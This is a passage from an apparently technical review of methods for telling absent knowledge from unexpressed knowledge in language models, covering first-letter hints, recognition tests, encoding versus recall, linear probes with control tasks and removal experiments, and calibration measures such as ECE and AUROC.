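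Asking the models to reason step by step also helped, even without a hint. It recovered 31.1 points more of the English words than the same number of plain retries did, but only 5.8 points more of the Chinese words. Many of the English failures were therefore failures to answer in a single word. Similarly, the preference-trained Qwen3 checkpoint could report its tastes better after reasoning in writing.

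### Unlocking a word or narrowing a search

The hint may work without triggering recall. A model told that the word begins with "u" could search its vocabulary for words with that letter and pick the one that best fits the definition. It would still need to have stored "unilateralism" and something about its meaning, so it wouldn't lack competence. But in that case, the model would never have come close to retrieving the word from the definition alone.

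Ambiguous definitions, where several words fit and the letter merely shows which one the tester wants, don't explain the result. Three human judges reviewed the 640 English definitions and, by majority vote, found that 330 had a single answer. The hint added 50.5 points on those and 50.1 on the rest.

Xia and colleagues also tested first-letter hints on invented words, giving the models a definition and each word's first letter. The models produced the invented word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese cases. They were clearly not building answers from letters, but this result doesn't rule out a search through real words, which would also have missed the invented ones.

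The researchers then used decoys, real words that nearly fit the definition. When given a decoy's first letter, the English models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of definitions. When given the right word's first letter, they produced the right word for 53% to 73% of the same definitions. Some of this gap arises because any listed synonym counted as the right word. With equal scoring, the models still produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

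A search for the word that best fits the definition would also favour the right word, so the most telling comparison is with decoys that fit about equally well. In English, the right word came out 61.8% of the time and the decoy 32.9%. Such a search would have difficulty explaining this difference, but the result rests on only 44 definitions, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 percentage points. The right word may also be more common, or may have appeared more often in training near language like the definition. In Chinese, the difference was 1.2 percentage points, which is no evidence either way.

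If the letter only narrowed a search, it should help more when few words begin with it. The models did recover slightly more of the words with rarer first letters (65%) than of those with the most common ones (56%), but the difference could be chance. I would not conclude from this that the letter unlocked a memory of "unilateralism".

 What it does show is that the model had the word and could match it to the definition with very little help.

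### Choosing from four options

The recognition test is harder to interpret than the hint test, though it looks simpler. Xia and colleagues counted a word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of the four orders, and as unrecognised if it chose it in at most one. Among words a model had failed to produce, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

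Showing the options in four orders gives limited protection against lucky guesses, because the models nearly always picked the same word whatever the order. A model that settled on a word at random would pass about 24% of the time, compared with about 5% for four independent guesses. The actual pass rates were much higher, at 89% in English and 78% in Chinese.

A bigger problem is that a model may choose "unilateralism" by elimination, because the other three words obviously don't fit. When the researchers replaced the right answer with the best-fitting wrong word, the models consistently chose that word in 28% to 41% of cases. When the right answer was an option, they consistently chose it at a rate 48 to 61 percentage points higher, so they were not relying on elimination alone.

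Using rarer words made the recognition test easier. The researchers tried a set that included "dittany" and "muntjac", expecting to find more words that the models couldn't recognise. They found fewer, because the wrong options now tended to come from distant subjects, and a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. A harder recognition test needs wrong options that are closer to the answer.

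With three closely related wrong options, the ratio fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. For four of the models, Xia and colleagues also required that the model define the word correctly when it saw the word on its own. The table shows how the ratio for those four models changes as the rules get stricter.

| Recognised words for each unrecognised one | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
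| **Original options** | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| **Close options and a correct definition** | 3.90 | 1.66 |
| **The same, counting any failed or unclear test as unrecognised** | 1.70 | 0.65 |

Under the harshest rule, most of the Chinese words count as unrecognised. That rule is deliberately punitive, and the definition test also rejects many words the model knows. Llama-3.1-8B passed it on only 78% of the Chinese words it could produce without help. Still, the Chinese result is much less secure than the English one. The 29.8-point gain is also less impressive than it looks, because a Chinese character reveals more of a word than a letter does.

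A failed recognition test is not good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge either. Given the correct first letter, the models produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised.

### Asking the model if the word is on the tip of its tongue

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state can report it. Xia and colleagues let the models do the same. They could reply with the word, with "TOT" if they felt they knew it but couldn't retrieve it, or with "DK" if they didn't know it. In a new conversation about unilateralism, Qwen2.5-72B again answered "isolationism". When the researchers rejected that answer and asked again in the same conversation, it replied that it didn't know the word.

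Rejecting a wrong answer at least makes clear that the question is about a different word. Otherwise, the model may answer about the wrong one. One model could produce "adventure" from its definition, but when asked in a new conversation for only the first letter, it guessed "E", apparently because the definition had led it to "escapade" instead.

Even so, "TOT" replies did not separate the words that models recognised from those they didn't. The odds of a "TOT" reply were 1.06 times as high for recognised words, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.50. If a model gave that reply for half of its unrecognised words, it would give it for about 51% of recognised ones at a ratio of 1.06, and for 60% at the top of the interval. The replies might therefore carry a little information, but not enough to be useful for a single word.

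How often a model replied "TOT" depended heavily on the model and the setting. Llama-3.1-70B did so for 10 of the 1,503 English definitions in new conversations, but for 78% of its recognised failures after a rejected answer. Across fourteen models tested on the English definitions, the number of "TOT" replies ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while the number of recognised failures varied only about fourfold.

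Human reports aren't direct readings of memory either. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* describes the current theory that people infer the tip-of-the-tongue feeling from whatever they can access, such as a familiar face. But people are usually right that they would recognise the word, whereas Qwen2.5-72B wrongly replied that it didn't know a word it could produce from one letter.

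### Encoding and recall as behaviour

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, apply the same distinction to facts. They call a stored fact "encoded" and define both encoding and recall by what a model does, which lets them test commercial models whose internals they can't examine. Other researchers look for stored answers in the activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question.

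One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers give the model the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. To test recall, they ask four short questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which give the bassist and ask for the band.

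The score for a question q is the share of clearly right or wrong answers that are right:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and knows it if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four short questions. Calderon and colleagues never allow reasoning in the encoding test, because a model might work out an answer that it hadn't stored. They run the short questions both with and without reasoning. The table shows the results for four of the models, as percentages of all facts.

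| | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| **GPT-5** | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| **Gemma 3 1B** | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning (26% to 34% in the detailed results). Among the Gemma models, increasing size mostly reduced the number of facts that weren't encoded at all. The 27-billion-parameter version encoded far more facts than the smallest one, but about two fifths of all the facts were still ones it had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning.

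Popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A wrong answer about something obscure is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model lacks the fact, at least for strong models and facts on Wikipedia.

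The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and recall, because encoding requires one success out of two and recall requires four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but recall only 66% (0.9⁴), even though every task was equally hard. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts from the direct questions and 74% from the reverse ones, but only about 65% from both. Someone who asks one ordinary question will therefore get a right answer more often than the table's 61.6%.

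The passages, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues left out answers that looked easy to guess. Another check would be to use passages about events after the model's training, where any success must come from the passage.

### Reverse questions

Language models often learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model may name Bobby Paterson when asked for the bassist of Love and Money, yet fail to name the band when asked about Paterson. Calderon and colleagues found this gap in all but one of their models.

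The gap between direct and reverse questions almost disappeared when the models could choose from four options. For nine of the thirteen models, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones in this format. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Once the model sees "Love and Money" among the options, it can recall who played bass in that band, which is the direction it already knows. It could choose correctly without any link from Paterson to the band. The options can also give answers away. One of the wrong options here is Friends Again, which the question mentions as the musicians' previous band. The multiple-choice result shows that the model knows enough to pick out the answer, but not whether it stored that knowledge in both directions.

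Gains from reasoning are similarly ambiguous. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. So it mostly seems to help models reach facts they have. But it raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, and a model that reasons can infer the answer to a reverse question by listing several bands and checking the bassist of each. Calderon and colleagues favour recall as the explanation because each fact takes only one step, though they accept that their evidence doesn't rule out inference.

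### Hints about facts

The letter hint lost almost all its effect when Xia and colleagues tried it on 300 facts about capital cities, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. It recovered 2.0% of the answers that four models had failed to produce but could recognise, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. Most of the models still recognised a large share of the answers they had failed to produce. Qwen2.5-72B recognised 100 of its 101. Some of those were products, which a model can pick out by their last digit without having stored them.

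Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, got a very different result with trivia and search-engine questions. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. On questions whose answers had two or more tokens, this corrected 22% to 49% of the errors across the 16 models tested. A plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Sok and colleagues gave each model one attempt before the hint, so their errors include many that are less persistent than Xia's. Their hints were also longer, averaging more than three characters, although single-character hints still helped. Trivia questions are also quite unlike multiplication. We can't conclude from Xia's 300 facts that hints work only for words, but each new kind of question needs its own positive control.

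A hint about a fact can also help someone guess an answer they never knew. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired the correct start of each answer with a false start from another answer of the same type, such as "L" for London. They matched the two starts by the probability the model had assigned to each beforehand, and used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely choices.

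If the hint were only a clue, the model should be equally confident when continuing from the right start or a wrong one. In four models, confidence was higher after the right start for 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models seem to recognise some right answers from their first token, but much less reliably than the number of corrected errors suggests.

Models also have trouble using that recognition. When the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B begin its answer with each of 36 possible first characters and choose the answer it was most confident in, accuracy improved only slightly, even though one of the answers was correct for two thirds of the questions. The model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer.

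## Probing the model's internal activations

Hints and multiple-choice questions depend on what a model outputs, so they miss information that is in its activations but never appears in its answers. A probe reads the activations directly. Unlike methods that turn activations into sentences, it needs labelled examples, and it can find only what the labels describe.

### How to train a linear probe

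Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model registers that a sentence is ungrammatical. The tester collects grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, runs the model on each one, and records the activations at one layer. The usual place is the last token, because by then the model has read the whole sentence. In LLaMA-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, each record is a list of 4,096 numbers, written h. A linear probe is a logistic regression like the one that Atkinson and colleagues fitted to the hotel choices, with a weight for each of these numbers:

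p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If there were only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant b of 0.5, then w · h + b would be 2.5 and the probability would be 0.92.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual quantity to minimise:

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

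The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label yᵢ of a sentence sᵢ. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the N training sentences. The tester chooses α and the layer using a second set of sentences, and measures accuracy or AUROC on a third. Choosing the layer using the test sentences would inflate the score, because one of several dozen layers may do well by luck.

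The test examples should also be of a kind the probe wasn't trained on. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, probed for whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They trained each probe on 29 of their 30 forms of argument and tested it on the one left out, so a probe that had only memorised the forms would have failed.

### Ranking the answers to one question

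Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well some score, such as a probability, separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives three scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B for two right answers and four wrong ones.

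| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volvo Buses (right)** | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Volvo (right)** | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| **BMW Group** | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| **BMW engines** | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| **BMW** | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| **Stellantis** | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

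Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so 3/8 of the pairs are in the right order. When the researchers show the model each answer and ask if it is correct, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores above two. Only the probe puts all eight pairs in the right order. However, it gives all six answers, including "Volvo Buses", a probability below one half, so a tester who used it to label single answers as right or wrong would have rejected them all.

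The study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the true answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer. For each of these, they used the model's own right answer and a wrong one it had produced at a high temperature, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which questions the model found easy.

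For every model and type of question, the probe had a higher average K than any score from the model's output. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be the gap between a K of 0.50 for the output score and 0.70 for the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mostly because Llama was better at judging answers when asked.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% when the study also required that no other wording of the true answer had appeared and that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain this, because the study's counts imply that the models produced over 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse, and a random ranking of that many would almost never put the true answer first.

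I am less sure that the probe was responding only to stored facts. The true answer came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so they may have differed in style. The study did not compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the text. The probe was also trained for this task, unlike the model's own scores. The result fits Calderon and colleagues' account of such gaps as failures of recall, but a high K doesn't show why the model never gives the answer.

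### What the output already contains

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions to check, half of them altered so that they no longer followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

The researchers then measured the margin, the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no". This alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but they were all positive, so the model always chose "yes". Moving the cut-off from zero to a single value fitted on other forms of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. The model could therefore express its verdict when asked differently, and most of what the probe had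 found was available without reading the model's activations.

Comparing the answers, the margin and the probe helps to locate a failure. In each row below, the answers are no better than chance.

| Margin | Probe | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Good | The model has a verdict, but its cut-off is in the wrong place |
| **Chance** | Good | Information is present that does not reach the output |
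| **Chance** | Chance | These measurements have found no verdict |

The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found must come from a difference in ranking, not a misplaced cut-off, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change that order. Some of the difference in ranking may still reflect the probe's training.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

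A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its training labels even if the model never learned that task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised control tasks to check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 3 and "ran" always tag 17. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

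selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **One hidden layer of 1,000 units** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| **One hidden layer of 10 units** | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the large one can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

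The control has to match whatever the probe might be memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would rescue a direct answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have succeeded using position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. The original probes' AUROC was higher than that of the retrained probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so the original probes were using more than position.

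*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because its control task is unlike language. The control task gives "love" the same tag every time, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which may not be the best strategy for grammar. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), other tests rated one probe as the least able to learn by itself, but it still scored 74% on the control task, so selectivity would have ranked it worst.

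Measuring how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels avoids some of these problems. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) recounts a case in which a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. A measure of the shortest description of the labels, given the activations, came to 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. The control's random tags were much harder to learn, even though the probe eventually predicted them almost as accurately.

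### Could the label come from the text alone?

A selective probe may still be detecting something trivial. If all the false statements in a test contain the word "not", the probe can identify them by detecting that word in the activations. A text-only classifier, like those Singh and colleagues used, can check for this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple version that counts how often each word appears in a prompt and gives rare words more weight. The same kind of classifier is then fitted to these counts as to the activations, on the same split of the data. The researchers did this with single words, pairs of words, short runs of characters and prompt length, and used the best result as the baseline.

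Such baselines have cast doubt on some impressive findings. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. But Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the known and unknown texts often came from different periods, so a classifier that never queried the model could separate them by topic and style. One such probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on texts split by date, but 0.54 and 0.52 on a test without that split.

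The baseline can even outperform the probe. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read from a model's activations what would have followed from an option it had not chosen. The probe got 2.0% of 293 test pairs right, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice.

A probe may predict that a model will get a question wrong just because the question is about history and the model is bad at history. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) estimates how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtracts that from the predictor's actual score. The difference is a rough estimate of what the predictor learned from the model, because information from the question and from the model may not simply add up.

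Another model's activations are a harder baseline to beat than word counts, for the same reason that the consensus baseline was useful for self-reports. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict a model's correctness from its own activations with probes that use a different model's. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

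To check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model learned, the tester trains the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights, using the same text. Random layers still preserve much information about which words occurred and where, and a probe can use it. If the probe does as well on the random network as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang cite work in which giving the probe fewer training examples made the difference between trained and random networks clearer.

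The probe has to beat baselines too simple to do the processing being tested for, but neither baseline has to be at chance. The activations are computed from the text, so a powerful enough classifier could work out from the text anything they contain about it. In the logic test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96, well above the 0.76 for a measure of shared words and 0.64 for a separate text encoder. The probe also scored 0.90 on the 73 altered conclusions that used essentially the same words as the true ones. Word counts can't distinguish those conclusions from the true ones, so the network must have done some relevant processing.

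### Is the information used?

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. Researchers test this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If w has length 1, this formula removes everything that lies along it:

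h′ = h − (h · w)w

The researchers trained a probe for a property, removed its direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the stripped activations. Since any large removal does damage, they also tested removing the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

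| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of speech, 12 tags** | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| **Names, such as people and places** | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| **Start of a phrase** | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's performance much more than removing random directions, so BERT was using that information or something closely tied to it. Probes could also detect where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm removal did. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can read information the model doesn't use.

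Phrase-boundary information went unused only at that point in the network and in that task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removals lowered accuracy less, so phrase boundaries may help BERT a little when it has to guess.

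As a shortcut, many researchers remove only the direction that their first probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second.

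Jiang found both outcomes in small networks. On a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, removing one direction lowered one model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe worked as well as the old one. On two other tracking tasks, one of which was whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. That small drop understated how much the networks needed the information. When Jiang kept removing directions, up to a limit of 100, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 4%.

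A single removal can mislead, but training a new probe afterward is an easy check. If the new probe still succeeds, the removal hasn't tested whether the network needs the information. Even repeated removal removes only information that a linear probe can read. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51% after 23 removals, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the network still solved the task. It may have kept the information in a form that linear probes miss.

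Removal also differs from attribution similarity, which compares the components behind a choice with those behind a report. A model might need information to do a task but have no access to it when describing the task.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives an example of information that is present in a model but fails to guide its answers. Probes on six open models could tell whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Simple word-sequence classifiers could too, so the clues were in the surface wording. But the models' own answers failed to separate the texts and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI, a reversed ranking that changing the cut-off can't fix.

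Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages, while what probes could read from the texts barely changed. The training had mostly altered how the model turned existing information into an answer. On another task, models judged statements with and without "not", and probes could read almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were fine-tuned.

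A successful probe doesn't show that a model has a competence it can't express, because information that doesn't affect what the model does is not yet a competence. A tester can look for a gap between the information and the behavior with two probes, as *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) does. One predicts the correct option, and the other predicts the option the model will choose. Both did better than the models' own accuracy would suggest, so the activations contained the correct answer as well as the different answer the model gave.

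### False answers that look like recall

Even a probe for correct answers may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". This association helps a model correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false. A model may have no such association to draw on when it answers a question about an obscure person.

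The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they stopped the last token from drawing on the tokens that name the subject, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. The model gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained detectors to separate right answers from each kind of error.

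| Detector | AUROC on associated errors | AUROC on unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe on the last token** | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| **Probe on the subject's name** | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| **Probability of the answer** | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes work well when the model has nothing to draw on, but much less well when it recalls a false association. The activations then resemble those behind true answers at each stage, from the representation of the name to the last token. Some of that resemblance comes from how the researchers sorted the errors, since they required the name to have a strong influence. But separate interventions on the name's representation and on the last token showed the same pattern. The AUROC of 0.69 is also above chance, so the activations do differ somewhat between the false associations and the true answers.

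Associated errors are most common for popular subjects, which people are most likely to ask about. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular, while unassociated errors made up 34% and 94%. Someone who tested a detector mostly on obscure people would therefore overestimate how well it would do with famous ones.

The detectors partly help to tell absent competence from present competence, because they are decent at recognising when a model is making things up from nothing. But when the model says Obama was born in Chicago, the probe may pick up real recall of a link between the man and the city, even though he wasn't born there. Only checking the answer against the facts will reveal the error. Gekhman and colleagues' design is less prone to this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so familiarity with the subject alone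 can't produce the right order. In the Volvo case, the probe ranked "BMW" low despite its strong link to "B58".

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or token. In the logic test, probes on the first four layers of Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, but by layer 16 they reached 0.95. The right token can also vary between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test or like ordinary use. In five models, the probes worked best on the last token in the middle or late layers. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, probes on the last token were near chance in all but the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged the probe's score over every token in the prompt. A signal that is too faint at any one token can be detectable when the tester combines many tokens.

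The information may also be encoded in a way that no weighted sum of activations can recover. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they differ. Raising the weight on one activation helps with half of the "yes" cases and hurts with the other half, so a linear probe can't rank the cases better than chance. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule easily. Sion cites a real example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a nonlinear representation of the board. However, a more powerful probe can also memorise more, so the control task becomes more important.

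A probe's failure is more informative when there is a positive control. Villuri and colleagues gave models a series of moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and asked whether a stated final position was correct. They chose false positions that nobody could spot without following the moves. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the probe could detect a verdict on this kind of task. On paths too long for the models to follow without writing anything down, the probe fell to 0.58 and the margin to 0.54. This is reasonable evidence that the models had lost track of the position, though their activations could still have encoded some trace of it nonlinearly.

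## Does confidence track correctness?

On the long paths, the models had probably lost track of the position, but they still answered. Users could cope with such failures if a model's confidence fell whenever it lost track. Confidence here means any score for how likely an answer is to be right, whether the model states it or the tester calculates it from the model's output. Scores can be about right on average (calibration) without helping to tell wrong answers from right ones (discrimination), so a tester has to measure the two separately.

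### Calibration and discrimination

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. But its right and wrong answers all get the same number, so the number can't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

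ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares three imaginary models that each get 50 out of 100 questions right.

| | ECE | AUROC |
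|---|---|---|
| **50% for every answer** | 0 | 0.50 |
| **80% for 50 answers (40 right), 20% for the other 50 (10 right)** | 0 | 0.80 |
| **95% for every right answer, 85% for every wrong one** | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The last model is badly overconfident, but someone who had seen its record could keep the answers at 95%, discard those at 85% and never be misled. A formula fitted to past results can correct this kind of overconfidence, but it can't help with the first model, because that model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

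### Why accuracy has to be equal

AUROC also depends on how hard the questions are. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why. Suppose an observer has to accept true statements and reject false ones. The evidence for each statement is a number that tends to be higher for true statements, with random variation. The observer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages for true and false statements, in standard deviations:

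d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An observer who accepts 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2.

An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the cut-off. If d′ is 1, this observer gets 69% of the statements right and has an AUROC of 0.66. If d′ is 2, the observer gets 84% right and has an AUROC of 0.80. The observer makes full use of the evidence in both cases, so the higher AUROC comes entirely from the easier task.

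Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that would give an ideal observer the measured relation between confidence and correctness. If an observer with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of only 0.66, meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is then 0.5, so confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind the answers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d′ doesn't apply to open-ended questions, because the model isn't choosing between two alternatives. Calculating it anyway gives a ratio near 1, however well confidence tracks correctness. Cacioli instead calculates the fraction by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. On this measure, the three imaginary models would score 0, 0.28 and 1. The next table gives the results for four open models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the probability of each answer as the confidence.

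| | Right answers | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, base model** | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| **Mistral-7B, fine-tuned** | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| **Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned** | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| **Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned** | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.15 |

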